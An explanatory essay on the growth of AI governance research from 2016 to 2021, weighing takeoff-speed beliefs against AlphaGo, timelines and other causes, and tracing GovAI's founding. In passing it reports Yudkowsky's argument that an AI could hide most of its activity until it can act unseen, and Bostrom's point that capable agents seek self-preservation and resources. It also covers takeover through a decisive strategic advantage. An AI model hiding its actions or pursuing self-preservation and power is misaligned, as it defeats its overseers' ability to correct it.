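# The Growth of AI Governance Research Before ChatGPT, 2016–2021, and What Caused It

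## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions, public and private, that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The term also refers to the study of these things, which is a young research field. Its first dedicated centres opened between 2016 and 2021, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. In the same period the field gained a large private funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought language models to general attention, until 30 November 2022.

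People who worried about extreme risks from AI at first put much of their effort into technical research. Then some of them, and some of their funding, moved towards institutions and policy as well, a shift we can call the governance turn. One argument is that ChatGPT cannot explain the turn, because the field grew before ChatGPT, so beliefs about "takeoff" must explain it instead. On this view, people decided how abruptly they thought AI would pass from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, and chose their work accordingly.

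ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so it cannot have caused anyone to found a centre in 2018. That does not show that beliefs about takeoff caused the growth, because there are other possible causes. The founders and funders of 2016 also had beliefs about how soon powerful AI would come. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol were fresh in their memories, and some of them had a great deal of money to give away. The case for takeoff beliefs has to be weighed against these other explanations.

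### Governance and technical safety

Technical AI safety is the scientific and engineering work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend and finding out when they do not. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an account of Open Philanthropy's grants, Berger and Oehlsen include in this category interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and methods that help people supervise systems whose work is hard to check. Under policy and governance, they list safety standards, think tanks, proposals to bind large developers to certain practices, and research into international institutions.

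GovAI divides most of its own research among four topics: how AI developers should decide what to build and release, how governments can regulate them, what international coordination can achieve, and how access to computing power affects the outcome. It focuses mainly on threats to security, but it also supports work on unemployment, inequality and privacy.

For example, an engineer who finds a way to make a model refuse requests for help with a cyberattack is doing technical safety work. Whether the company must use that method, who checks that it does, and what happens if a competitor abroad ignores it are governance questions, which a better training method will not answer.

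### Timelines and takeoff

Open Philanthropy used the term "transformative AI" for AI powerful enough to raise these worries. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more concrete definition, which could be met in any of three ways. AI systems might do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some world-changing technology. They might perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016. Or a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might become powerful enough to drive the transition by itself. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could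 be transformative while lacking many human abilities.

*Timelines* are beliefs about how soon transformative or human-level AI will arrive. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, but insisted that the only defensible position was very high uncertainty. His estimate covers arrival by about 2036 and doesn't address how fast further developments would follow.

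*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, leaving society little time to react. A gradual takeoff lasts years or decades and has large visible effects along the way. Many writers call the gradual kind "slow", which is confusing because the word's meaning has changed. The 2014 reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three categories: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A three-year takeoff was therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition in 2014, but many people writing a few years later would call it slow.

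In a 2023 essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described timelines and takeoff as a two-by-two grid. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities), might come soon or late, and the takeoff after it might be slow or fast. A person could coherently expect any of the four combinations. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces the passage.

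*AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes a soon and fast takeoff, in which a superhuman programmer, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence follow within months of one another in 2027. Altman's later position is that takeoff is soon but gradual. Zvi quotes his statement that "the takeoff has started" in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Altman also observed that life had so far changed surprisingly little.

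Human-level AI could arrive late and still lead to a fast takeoff. Perhaps nobody builds it until 2100, but it then behaves like the "seed AI" Bostrom describes, which designs a smarter version of itself, which designs a smarter one again, until superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. Some people instead defend a late arrival with a gradual takeoff. One commenter under the LessWrong post took 2050 as the date of arrival and expected a slow takeoff, arguing that ordinary computers face limits which the brain already approaches and that more exotic machines will not be ready in time.

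Neither timelines nor takeoff speed determines the other, but one may still affect the other. Altman favours short timelines partly because he expects them to make a slow takeoff more likely. He argues that if the world put off building AGI for ten years while chips kept improving, a large stock of unused computing power would build up (a "compute overhang"), and the first AGI could use it all at once.

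This distinction determines what counts as evidence about the governance turn. A founder who wrote in 2016 that powerful AI might be 20 years away was stating a timeline. To support the takeoff explanation, a document needs to make a claim about how long or abrupt the transition to powerful AI would be, and preferably show that the claim affected what its author did. It is at least easy to imagine how views about takeoff could affect interest in governance. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman prefers a gradual transition because it gives institutions time to adapt and to regulate.

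### The book, the institute and the movement

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's prospects, including how humanity might end. GovAI was first based at the institute, which closed in 2024.

In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in the summer of 2014, Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would be very hard to control, because almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. He left open whether human-level AI was years or centuries away, but he thought superintelligence would probably follow it quickly, with a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. The book sold well, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended it. From 2014 onwards, anyone who took up AI risk was therefore likely to meet an argument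 about takeoff early on, which makes the takeoff explanation plausible. It also makes the explanation hard to test, because when everyone in a circle has read about a belief, it will appear in their writing whether or not they acted on it.

Many of the readers who took the book most seriously belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or a given career. Global poverty was a leading concern when the movement began. Some members came to hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, since most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. On that view, even a modest chance of a catastrophe that ends or permanently damages civilisation deserves a great deal of attention. The circle was small, and Karnofsky describes three young researchers, Dario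 Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, as his main technical advisers on AI and as close friends from effective altruism and from GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one in Seoul. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, so no machine can examine them all. AlphaGo learned plausible moves from human games, then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. During a match it searched only the promising lines of play. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that more than 200 million people watched, and that the victory came a decade before many experts had thought possible. Demis Hassabis runs DeepMind and was writing for an anniversary, but the match did draw wide attention. Google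 reported at the time that tens of millions of people in China followed the live streams and that sales of Go boards surged in Korea.

A result that arrives ten years earlier than expected seems like a reason to shorten timelines. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff, because takeoff begins at general human ability, and a program that plays one board game superbly is far from that.

### Language models before and after ChatGPT

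OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full one, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam.

Governance researchers knew about GPT-2 early. The acknowledgements in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) thank Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, and Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, for comments on drafts. The media covered GPT-2 widely within a day or two, as Howard (2019) noted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. But newspaper readers could not easily try it, because even the small version came as code and model files for researchers.

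GPT-3 was less accessible than its fame among programmers suggests. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI began selling software developers access to its language technology (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*). Developers used the models through an API, an interface that lets one program call on another. The API opened as a private beta, and OpenAI approved customers and uses case by case. Nine months later, *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) counted more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers. Other people could encounter GPT-3 in someone else's search box or game, perhaps without learning its name. OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, but its invitation was still to developers (OpenAI, 2021).

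ChatGPT changed access to the technology more than the technology itself. It was a refined version of a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI (2022) released it on a free web page as a "research preview". According to a journalistic account that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users in five days. User numbers don't directly measure public awareness, but a million users after five days is a very different audience from tens of thousands of developers after nine months.

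### Two governance turns

"Governance turn" can refer to the founding of research institutions between 2016 and 2021 by a fairly small number of academics, former officials and grant-makers, with little public notice. It can also refer to the entry of AI risk into mass politics after 2022, when heads of government began giving speeches about it and legislators began writing bills. Berger and Oehlsen observe that since ChatGPT came out, governments, especially those of the United States and China, have prioritized AI competitiveness and the supply of advanced chips. They also mention proposals such as California's SB 53, which covers the safety practices of large AI developers.

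ChatGPT came too late to cause the founding of the institutions, but it may have done a great deal to cause the politics of AI after 2022. People who disagree about whether ChatGPT caused the governance turn could therefore both be right, if they mean different events. The claim about takeoff beliefs is most plausible for the institutions, because their founders and funders were few and wrote down many of their reasons. Legislators and voters after 2022 are a far larger and more mixed group, and showing that many of them had any view of takeoff would require separate evidence.

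The main events fall in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears in Britain |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy begins its work on AI safety |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky announces that AI risk will be a major priority for Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | The Global Politics of AI Research Group starts at Yale |
| 2017 | The Governance of AI Program starts at Oxford |
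| 2018 | Dafoe founds GovAI within the Future of Humanity Institute; GovAI publishes its research agenda |
| Early 2019 | CSET opens at Georgetown University |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model |
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 to approved developers |
| 2021 | GovAI leaves Oxford and becomes an independent non-profit |
| November 2021 | OpenAI ends the waiting list for GPT-3 |
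| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

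## Why would beliefs about takeoff speed lead anyone to governance?

In 2014, the year Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord asked which speed of takeoff people should hope for. They were Oxford researchers writing for the Global Priorities Project, a small group that tried to bring effective altruist ideas into policy. They preferred a gradual, or slow, takeoff because safety researchers could then study something close to the AI that worried them, instead of guessing what it would look like. Concern would also spread well beyond specialists, perhaps until AI safety had as much public support as work on climate change, and that could bring hundreds of times the effort made so far. They also thought a slow takeoff was more likely to be multipolar, with several actors holding comparable AI, since a commercial developer would probably license out copies and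 competitors would have time to catch up.

Despite this, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs, because one more person would make the most difference there. If, for illustration, 100 people will ever work on the problem in a fast takeoff and 10,000 in a slow one, an extra researcher adds 1 per cent to the total effort in a fast takeoff and 0.01 per cent in a slow one. They limited this advice to technical work. They thought that anyone choosing an overall strategy should not take a fast takeoff for granted, because the strategy might change how likely it is, and that people should push towards a slow takeoff whenever they could.

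So a person could expect a fast takeoff and go into policy to prevent it. Someone who expected a gradual takeoff had a reason to wait, because if governments and universities were going to put many people on the subject later, the work of a few researchers in 2016 might hardly matter. Laws and treaties take years to negotiate, and early researchers can influence what later ones work on. These are decent reasons to start early, but neither follows from a view about takeoff speed.

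### The argument from gradual takeoff

Spelled out, the argument that leads from gradual takeoff to governance has four steps:

1. If takeoff is gradual, AI will have large effects on work, war and the economy well before it is far beyond human ability.
2. The public and governments will see these effects and take alarm while there is still time to act.
3. Several companies and countries will stay in contention, so the outcome will depend on the rules and bargains among them.
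4. Policy can therefore change how the transition goes, and people who care about the outcome should work on policy.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should worry about getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI would arrive while conventional wisdom still placed it thirty years away, so researchers would need a complete technical solution beforehand, with no chance to test it. Whoever built the first system could then apply that solution without lobbying anybody.

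Alexander's essay shows that the inference came easily to someone who knew the takeoff debate well. But he wrote it after the research centres had opened, so it can't show that their founders reasoned this way.

### How slow is a slow takeoff?

The gradualist Alexander had in mind was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI when he published an essay on takeoff speeds in February 2018. People had argued for years about "fast" and "slow" takeoff without agreeing on what would settle the question, and Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

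At a constant rate, output must grow about 19 per cent a year to double in four years and 100 per cent to double in one. By Astral Codex Ten's figure, world output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year. Christiano therefore expected several years of growth at more than six times the usual rate before a year at about 36 times the usual rate. He expected the same pattern at an earlier stage, with an eight-year doubling (9 per cent a year) before the first two-year doubling (41 per cent a year).

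Growth doesn't have to be constant within the four years. If output grew by 10, 15, 22 and 35 per cent in successive years, it would slightly more than double, and a following year of 100 per cent growth would complete a slow takeoff. If it grew by 3, 3, 5 and 40 per cent, it would rise by only 56 per cent before the same year of 100 per cent growth, and the takeoff would be fast. People would have far more warning in the slow takeoff.

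Even so, Christiano's slow takeoff is quick by the standards of politics. Robin Hanson, an economist who had defended gradual progress a decade earlier, was thinking of decades. A law that takes two years to draft and another two to come into force would take as long as Christiano's entire four-year doubling. This short timescale gives gradualists a better reason to start early than the expectation that governments will eventually take an interest.

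Economic output may also be a poor measure of how much warning people would get. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. AI could improve steadily for years while its part of the economy remained too small to affect the total, then dominate the total almost at once.

A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can do anything people do, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the total first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, taking the total from two to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced only 1/81 as much as people, so total output rose from about one unit to two over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output takes it past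 a full doubling. Total output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which only just counts as a slow takeoff.

The result changes if AI output grows tenfold each year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces an eighth as much as people do. If the rest of the economy grows at an ordinary 3 per cent a year, total output would have risen by only about a quarter in the previous four years. That is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although AI output grew at the same rate throughout. Whether the public gets its warning depends partly on this growth rate, and partly on whether people notice advances that national accounts miss, such as a machine doing something nobody thought it could.

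### Would governments notice, and would they act?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued for fast takeoff longer than almost anyone, doubted there would be any warning. In his September 2021 dialogue with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

Part of his reasoning was that useful AI has to get past regulators before it can affect the economy, while dangerous AI does not. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up most of the remaining time, so a machine that designed one in an hour would change little. He also argued that an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to wait, then to act once it was certain of hiding everything. Even if its abilities improved smoothly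 between those points, people would see nothing until the catastrophe.

Yudkowsky also doubted that alarm would lead governments to act well. Christiano had written that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged. Yudkowsky replied that the world had panicked about Covid, but the American drug regulator remained slow, and rich countries stopped trying to build vaccine factories once they had most of what they needed. He said politicians did not even discuss the measures that he and his friends would have taken at once.

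Covid is mixed evidence. Governments were not indifferent, since they closed borders and schools within weeks and spent enormous sums. Yudkowsky's narrower point is harder to answer, because alarmed governments do turn to the measures they already know. But a gradualist can accept that and draw the opposite conclusion, that if officials will only consider familiar options in a crisis, someone needs to work those options out and make them familiar beforehand, which is much of what a policy research centre does.

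Gradual change might also cause no alarm, leaving governments with time to act but no motive. Each year in which AI becomes more capable and nothing terrible happens gives people another reason to dismiss those who worry, and people will be reluctant to restrain AI once the economy relies on it. Companies have an incentive to fix the faults that customers notice, but hidden faults may remain.

### Why a fast takeoff might also call for governance

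Alexander's contrast assumes that the first developer in a fast takeoff will be careful and well-meaning. If it isn't, the problem is that it can proceed without asking anyone. Someone who expects a fast takeoff therefore has at least as much reason as someone who expects a slow one to care who that developer is, what it owes to others and whether it had to hurry.

If the first project to succeed gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other actor, then coming second is worth very little, and each project is tempted to skip safety tests that would delay it by a few months. No government can fix this during a takeoff that lasts a week, so any agreement to slow down or share information has to exist before takeoff begins. A government that learns a company is close to building a system this powerful may also nationalise the company, and it would be better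 if the officials who took over understood the safety problem. But telling them how powerful the system will be makes nationalisation more likely. Deciding what to tell them is a governance problem that gets worse as the expected takeoff gets faster.

A gradual takeoff with many competitors raises different worries from a takeoff with a single winner, but not obviously fewer. Companies that earn large profits from AI become harder to persuade to give up any of those profits for safety, and they gain the means to influence their regulators. Many firms may neglect safety because their rivals do. Governance looks more important in this scenario but also more difficult, so someone who stops expecting a single winner might reasonably feel less sure what to do.

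The argument also depends on several actors staying in contention, which gradual progress does not guarantee. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, considered whether advanced AI could let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She thought this less likely without a sudden jump in ability, but still possible. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) put the chance at 30 per cent or more, even if Christiano was right about everything else.

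Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, started from Christiano's own slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He observed that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology has been enough to win almost any war. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that Germany in 1939, sent back to 1910, could probably have beaten the whole world. If history speeds up 10 to 100 times, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is between about 4 months and 3 years, and technology companies sometimes have leads of that size.

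Kokotajlo argued that a project can get ahead of all the others without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. This was his reply to the usual objection that no project can innovate that fast. If every project can use all published discoveries and each also keeps some of its own secret, the project with the most secrets is ahead of all the others, even though together they discover far more. Leaks and spies would narrow the gap, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind had gone years without a profit. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies "going quiet" early in the transition, some of them with huge investments and others under state ownership.

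The weakest part is the size of the lead. In his sketch it narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial history. The multiplier he began with gives only 5 to 50 years, so the higher range assumes progress has sped up further by then. He called the sketch an argument by analogy. Still, it shows that a person could accept Christiano's growth curve and keep the old worry about a single dominant project. That worry leads to a different kind of governance from the one in the four steps above.

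Gradualism does not have to move anyone out of technical research either. In a fast takeoff, people who already worry about catastrophe will have to do most of the safety work, whereas in a gradual one companies will handle the more obvious faults, because misbehaving products are bad for business. A technical researcher can respond by choosing problems that companies are likely to neglect, and there will be many of these if a full solution might take longer than the takeoff. Christiano, for example, did more than anyone to make gradualism respectable among people concerned with AI risk, and he spent these years on technical alignment research.

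### Policy from opposite beliefs

Two works from 2025 show that a person's interest in policy is a poor guide to their view of takeoff. One of them, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025), argues that AI able to do research would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but the paper estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. This makes little difference while AI's share is small, but once it rivals the human share, total research effort will grow at close to the AI rate.

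William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the same compression to the past. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Human deliberation and institutional timetables don't speed up along with technology. They conclude that people should start now on institutions that prevent extreme concentrations of power and on rules for matters such as the rights of digital beings, because there will be no time once the explosion has begun. A decade is long enough to count as a gradual takeoff, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are alarmed by how much would happen in it.

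The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The productivity gains from electric power took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they benefited much from the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and getting people to adopt them, and argue that safety rules, habits and the consequences of mistakes slow the later stages even when invention is rapid.

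They recommend resilience, meaning that society should be able to absorb shocks from AI whatever form they take, and research to reduce uncertainty. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal. In slides for a talk on the same work, Narayanan shortens the advice to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes both the slow diffusion and the speed limits.

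People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who think the idea is confused both recommend policy, but their policies are very different. The first group wants institutions in place before a short and chaotic period, while the second wants ordinary regulators to adapt as they go and sees more danger in overreaction. We therefore can't infer what a founder or funder in 2018 believed about takeoff just from their choice to work on or fund governance. The particular problems they chose are better evidence.

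### How gradualism spread

The takeoff debate is older than any of the governance centres. Astral Codex Ten recounts how Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in 2008 in front of thousands of blog readers. Hanson compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies and no single moment changed everything. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in anything from a few hours to a few years. Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains. That prediction looked worse as machine learning improved, and his side may have lost some followers because of it.

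Six years later, fast takeoff was still the main concern of people working on AI risk. Bostrom's book leaned toward it, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord observed that safety researchers had concentrated on fast scenarios, a focus the two considered sensible. The opposing case was also available. A timelines report by Open Philanthropy staff, now on Coefficient Giving's website, names Yudkowsky as a believer in fast takeoff and refers readers to an essay by Grace for the other side.

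Machine-learning researchers, most of whom were outside this circle, leaned towards gradual change. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a survey of people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. The survey went to 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo's victory, and 352 replied. Allan Dafoe, who later founded GovAI, was one of the paper's five authors.

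The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that this would happen at some point and then estimate what would follow. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording and the median answers:

| Event after high-level machine intelligence | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
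|---|---|---|
| Machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% |
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |

The median respondent put the chance of something like an intelligence explosion within two years at only one in ten, and gave even odds that vastly superhuman machines would take more than three decades. Answers to the two-year question varied a good deal, with the middle half running from 1 to 25 per cent.

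We should read such numbers cautiously, because the same people gave inconsistent timelines. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. When the researchers instead asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which should be no harder than doing every task, the answer was 122 years. People who give answers 77 years apart to nearly the same question probably don't have firm views about the two years after machines reach that level. We also can't learn from the survey what the early governance researchers believed, but it does show that by 2016 Dafoe and his co-authors were asking about timelines and takeoff separately, and that they knew most experts thought an explosion improbable.

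Among people concerned with AI risk, the most important month was February 2018. The forecasting project AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) on the 23rd. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress* found no compelling argument that a large jump was more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, but it called the question open. Christiano's essay and Grace's post followed on the 24th.

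Some readers changed their minds. One commenter under *Will AI See Sudden Progress?* reported having moved "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff (from a position of ignorance)", and another agreed. By September 2019, Kokotajlo had several times heard people dismiss the idea of a single AI exploding in capability by itself as unrealistic, often citing Christiano. He had no reason to exaggerate how persuasive this view was, since he was arguing against it, though he may have presented its least careful version.

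The terms also became more exact. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is continuous but very fast, and suggests that confusion between the two lay behind some claims that the case for AI risk had changed. In an article for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for Christiano's pattern in past growth. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not over the 1,200 years before, which at first looks like a fast transition on a much longer timescale. He decided it did not strictly qualify, because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and had then declined.

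The introduction to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* records that Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speed directly on a chat server on 14 September 2021. Much of the argument was about why people can build nuclear power stations while chimpanzees, whose brains are not very different, don't achieve even a tenth of that. Yudkowsky took this as proof that a small change in design can unlock abilities across many fields at once. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so easy improvements were left unmade. He argued that AI companies, which try very hard to make their products useful, would find such improvements one at a time. Yudkowsky agreed that this should affect the shape of the curve of AI progress but saw no reason to think it would make the curve smooth.

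Neither man persuaded the other. Yudkowsky remained the best-known holdout against gradualism, and even Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. The evidence that opinion generally shifted towards gradualism between 2018 and 2021 is decent but anecdotal. It comes from readers' comments and the impressions of people who took part.

These dates weaken the claim that takeoff beliefs drove the growth of governance research. Open Philanthropy's commitment to AI risk and the first groups at Yale and Oxford all came before the essays of February 2018. If belief in a gradual takeoff motivated the founders and funders, they must have reached it earlier than most of their circle, through Hanson or Grace or on their own. That is possible, and their own documents can show whether it happened.

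### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations for the growth of AI governance research are worth testing. They predict different timing for the growth, different reasons people would give for joining the field, and different choices of work. Several could be true at once. A funder might expect transformative AI within twenty years, think takeoff will be gradual, and notice that governments have started to publish AI strategies. That funder's interest in governance would not be evidence for any one of these causes over the others.

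The strongest evidence for the takeoff explanation would be someone who moved from technical work to governance and said they did so because they had changed their mind about takeoff speed. A document that recommends governance whether takeoff is fast or slow counts against the explanation. Belief in short timelines gives people a reason to spend more on both technical safety and governance, so it explains simultaneous growth in the two fields better than a change of mind about takeoff does.

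| Explanation | Timing | Stated reasons | Choice of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in gradual takeoff | Growth mostly follows the essays of February 2018, unless the founders were gradualists earlier | The transition will last years, with visible effects and several actors, so policy has time to work | Regulation, standards and agreements among many developers; a shift of effort away from technical safety |
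| Belief that transformative AI may come soon, at whatever speed | Growth follows events that shortened timelines, such as AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 | A real chance of transformative AI within a decade or two; takeoff speed left open or unmentioned | Technical safety and governance grow together; training people early; plans for both fast and gradual takeoffs |
| General interest in AI among governments and academics | Growth accompanies national AI strategies and new university programmes, including among people with no interest in extreme risk | Jobs, military competition, China, privacy, discrimination | Policy for existing or near-term uses of AI; advice that officials already want |
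| ChatGPT | Growth begins after 30 November 2022 | Chatbots, public concern and the sudden attention of politicians | Rules for large language models and the companies that sell them |

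## How did the Centre for the Governance of AI come about?

Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, is a political scientist who spent his early career studying war between great powers. He came to AI governance from outside AI research, not from technical safety work after changing his mind about takeoff. He described how he started in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. The interview was published in May 2018, but Dafoe had recorded it earlier at an effective altruism conference in London, probably in 2017, since he uses "2017 AI" to mean the AI of the day.

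### AlphaGo and a change of plan

Dafoe had been interested in AI since he was an undergraduate. He had followed Garry Kasparov's chess matches against the computer Deep Blue, and a graph in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had impressed him. Kurzweil projected the growth of computing power far into the future and marked where machines would match an insect, a human and all of humanity. The graph persuaded Dafoe that very powerful computers would probably exist within a hundred years, though he thought the comparisons were badly flawed and Kurzweil was too optimistic about the consequences.

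Dafoe started a doctorate at Cornell in science and technology studies, hoping to work on AI and humanity, but the department was more interested in how societies shape science. His master's thesis dealt partly with Japan, whose rulers tried to shut out the world until American warships arrived. He concluded that military and economic competition limits how far a society can choose its own path, an idea close to his later worry about AI races. He then moved to political science, where war and peace "distracted" him from AI, and later took a post at Yale.

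In those years he often ended conversations about AI by telling friends there was still time, because machines were worse than people at Go. He could no longer say this after AlphaGo's success, which he told Wiblin "sort of activated me". He had planned to start working on AI once he had tenure, but decided he couldn't wait and contacted Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute.

AlphaGo therefore led Dafoe to start earlier on work he already wanted to do. He had used Go as a rough measure of how far away powerful AI was, so the match made him expect it sooner. He did not cite any view about the length of takeoff as a reason for starting.

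Dafoe did discuss the speed of progress elsewhere in the interview, mostly giving reasons it might be surprisingly fast, including self-improving AI and a compute overhang. He also pointed out that training a system took between one million and 100 million times as much computing power as running it, so whoever trained the first AGI could use the same machines to run perhaps 10 million copies. Given these arguments for a fast takeoff, it seems unlikely that he chose governance because he expected gradual progress and plenty of time. But when Wiblin remarked that the research was needed fast, Dafoe replied that nobody knew how fast.

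He also thought governance researchers would have enough to do even if AI research stopped. With more data, sensors and computing power, the AI of 2017 might cause mass unemployment, give a few companies lasting control of world markets, or let a government watch everyone. It might also reveal the positions of the nuclear-armed submarines that countries rely on to retaliate after an attack. Accepting these risks doesn't require an opinion about superintelligence.

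Dafoe's account is good evidence about his own motives. He gave it within about two years of the events, and the dates fit, since his research group at Yale started in the year of AlphaGo's victory. But he was also trying to recruit his listeners, and a single turning point makes a better story than reasons that built up gradually. The account is much weaker evidence about the colleagues who joined him, and it doesn't explain why there was already someone at Oxford for him to contact.

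### Earlier work at Oxford

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute for most of its existence, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, when it closed. Sandberg (2024) recounts that Bostrom began a book in 2009 about risks to humanity's survival, and that the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, over the next two years.

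Some of its early work was about governance, though nobody had yet set up a programme with that name. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how a winner-takes-all race gives AI projects an incentive to cut back on safety.

On 1 July 2015, the University of Oxford announced a £1 million grant for policy and technical work at Bostrom's institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). The grant came through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), it was for a joint research centre that would develop policies for governments and industry leaders, with an explicit focus on the long term. Kumar puts the recommended amount at $1.5 million.

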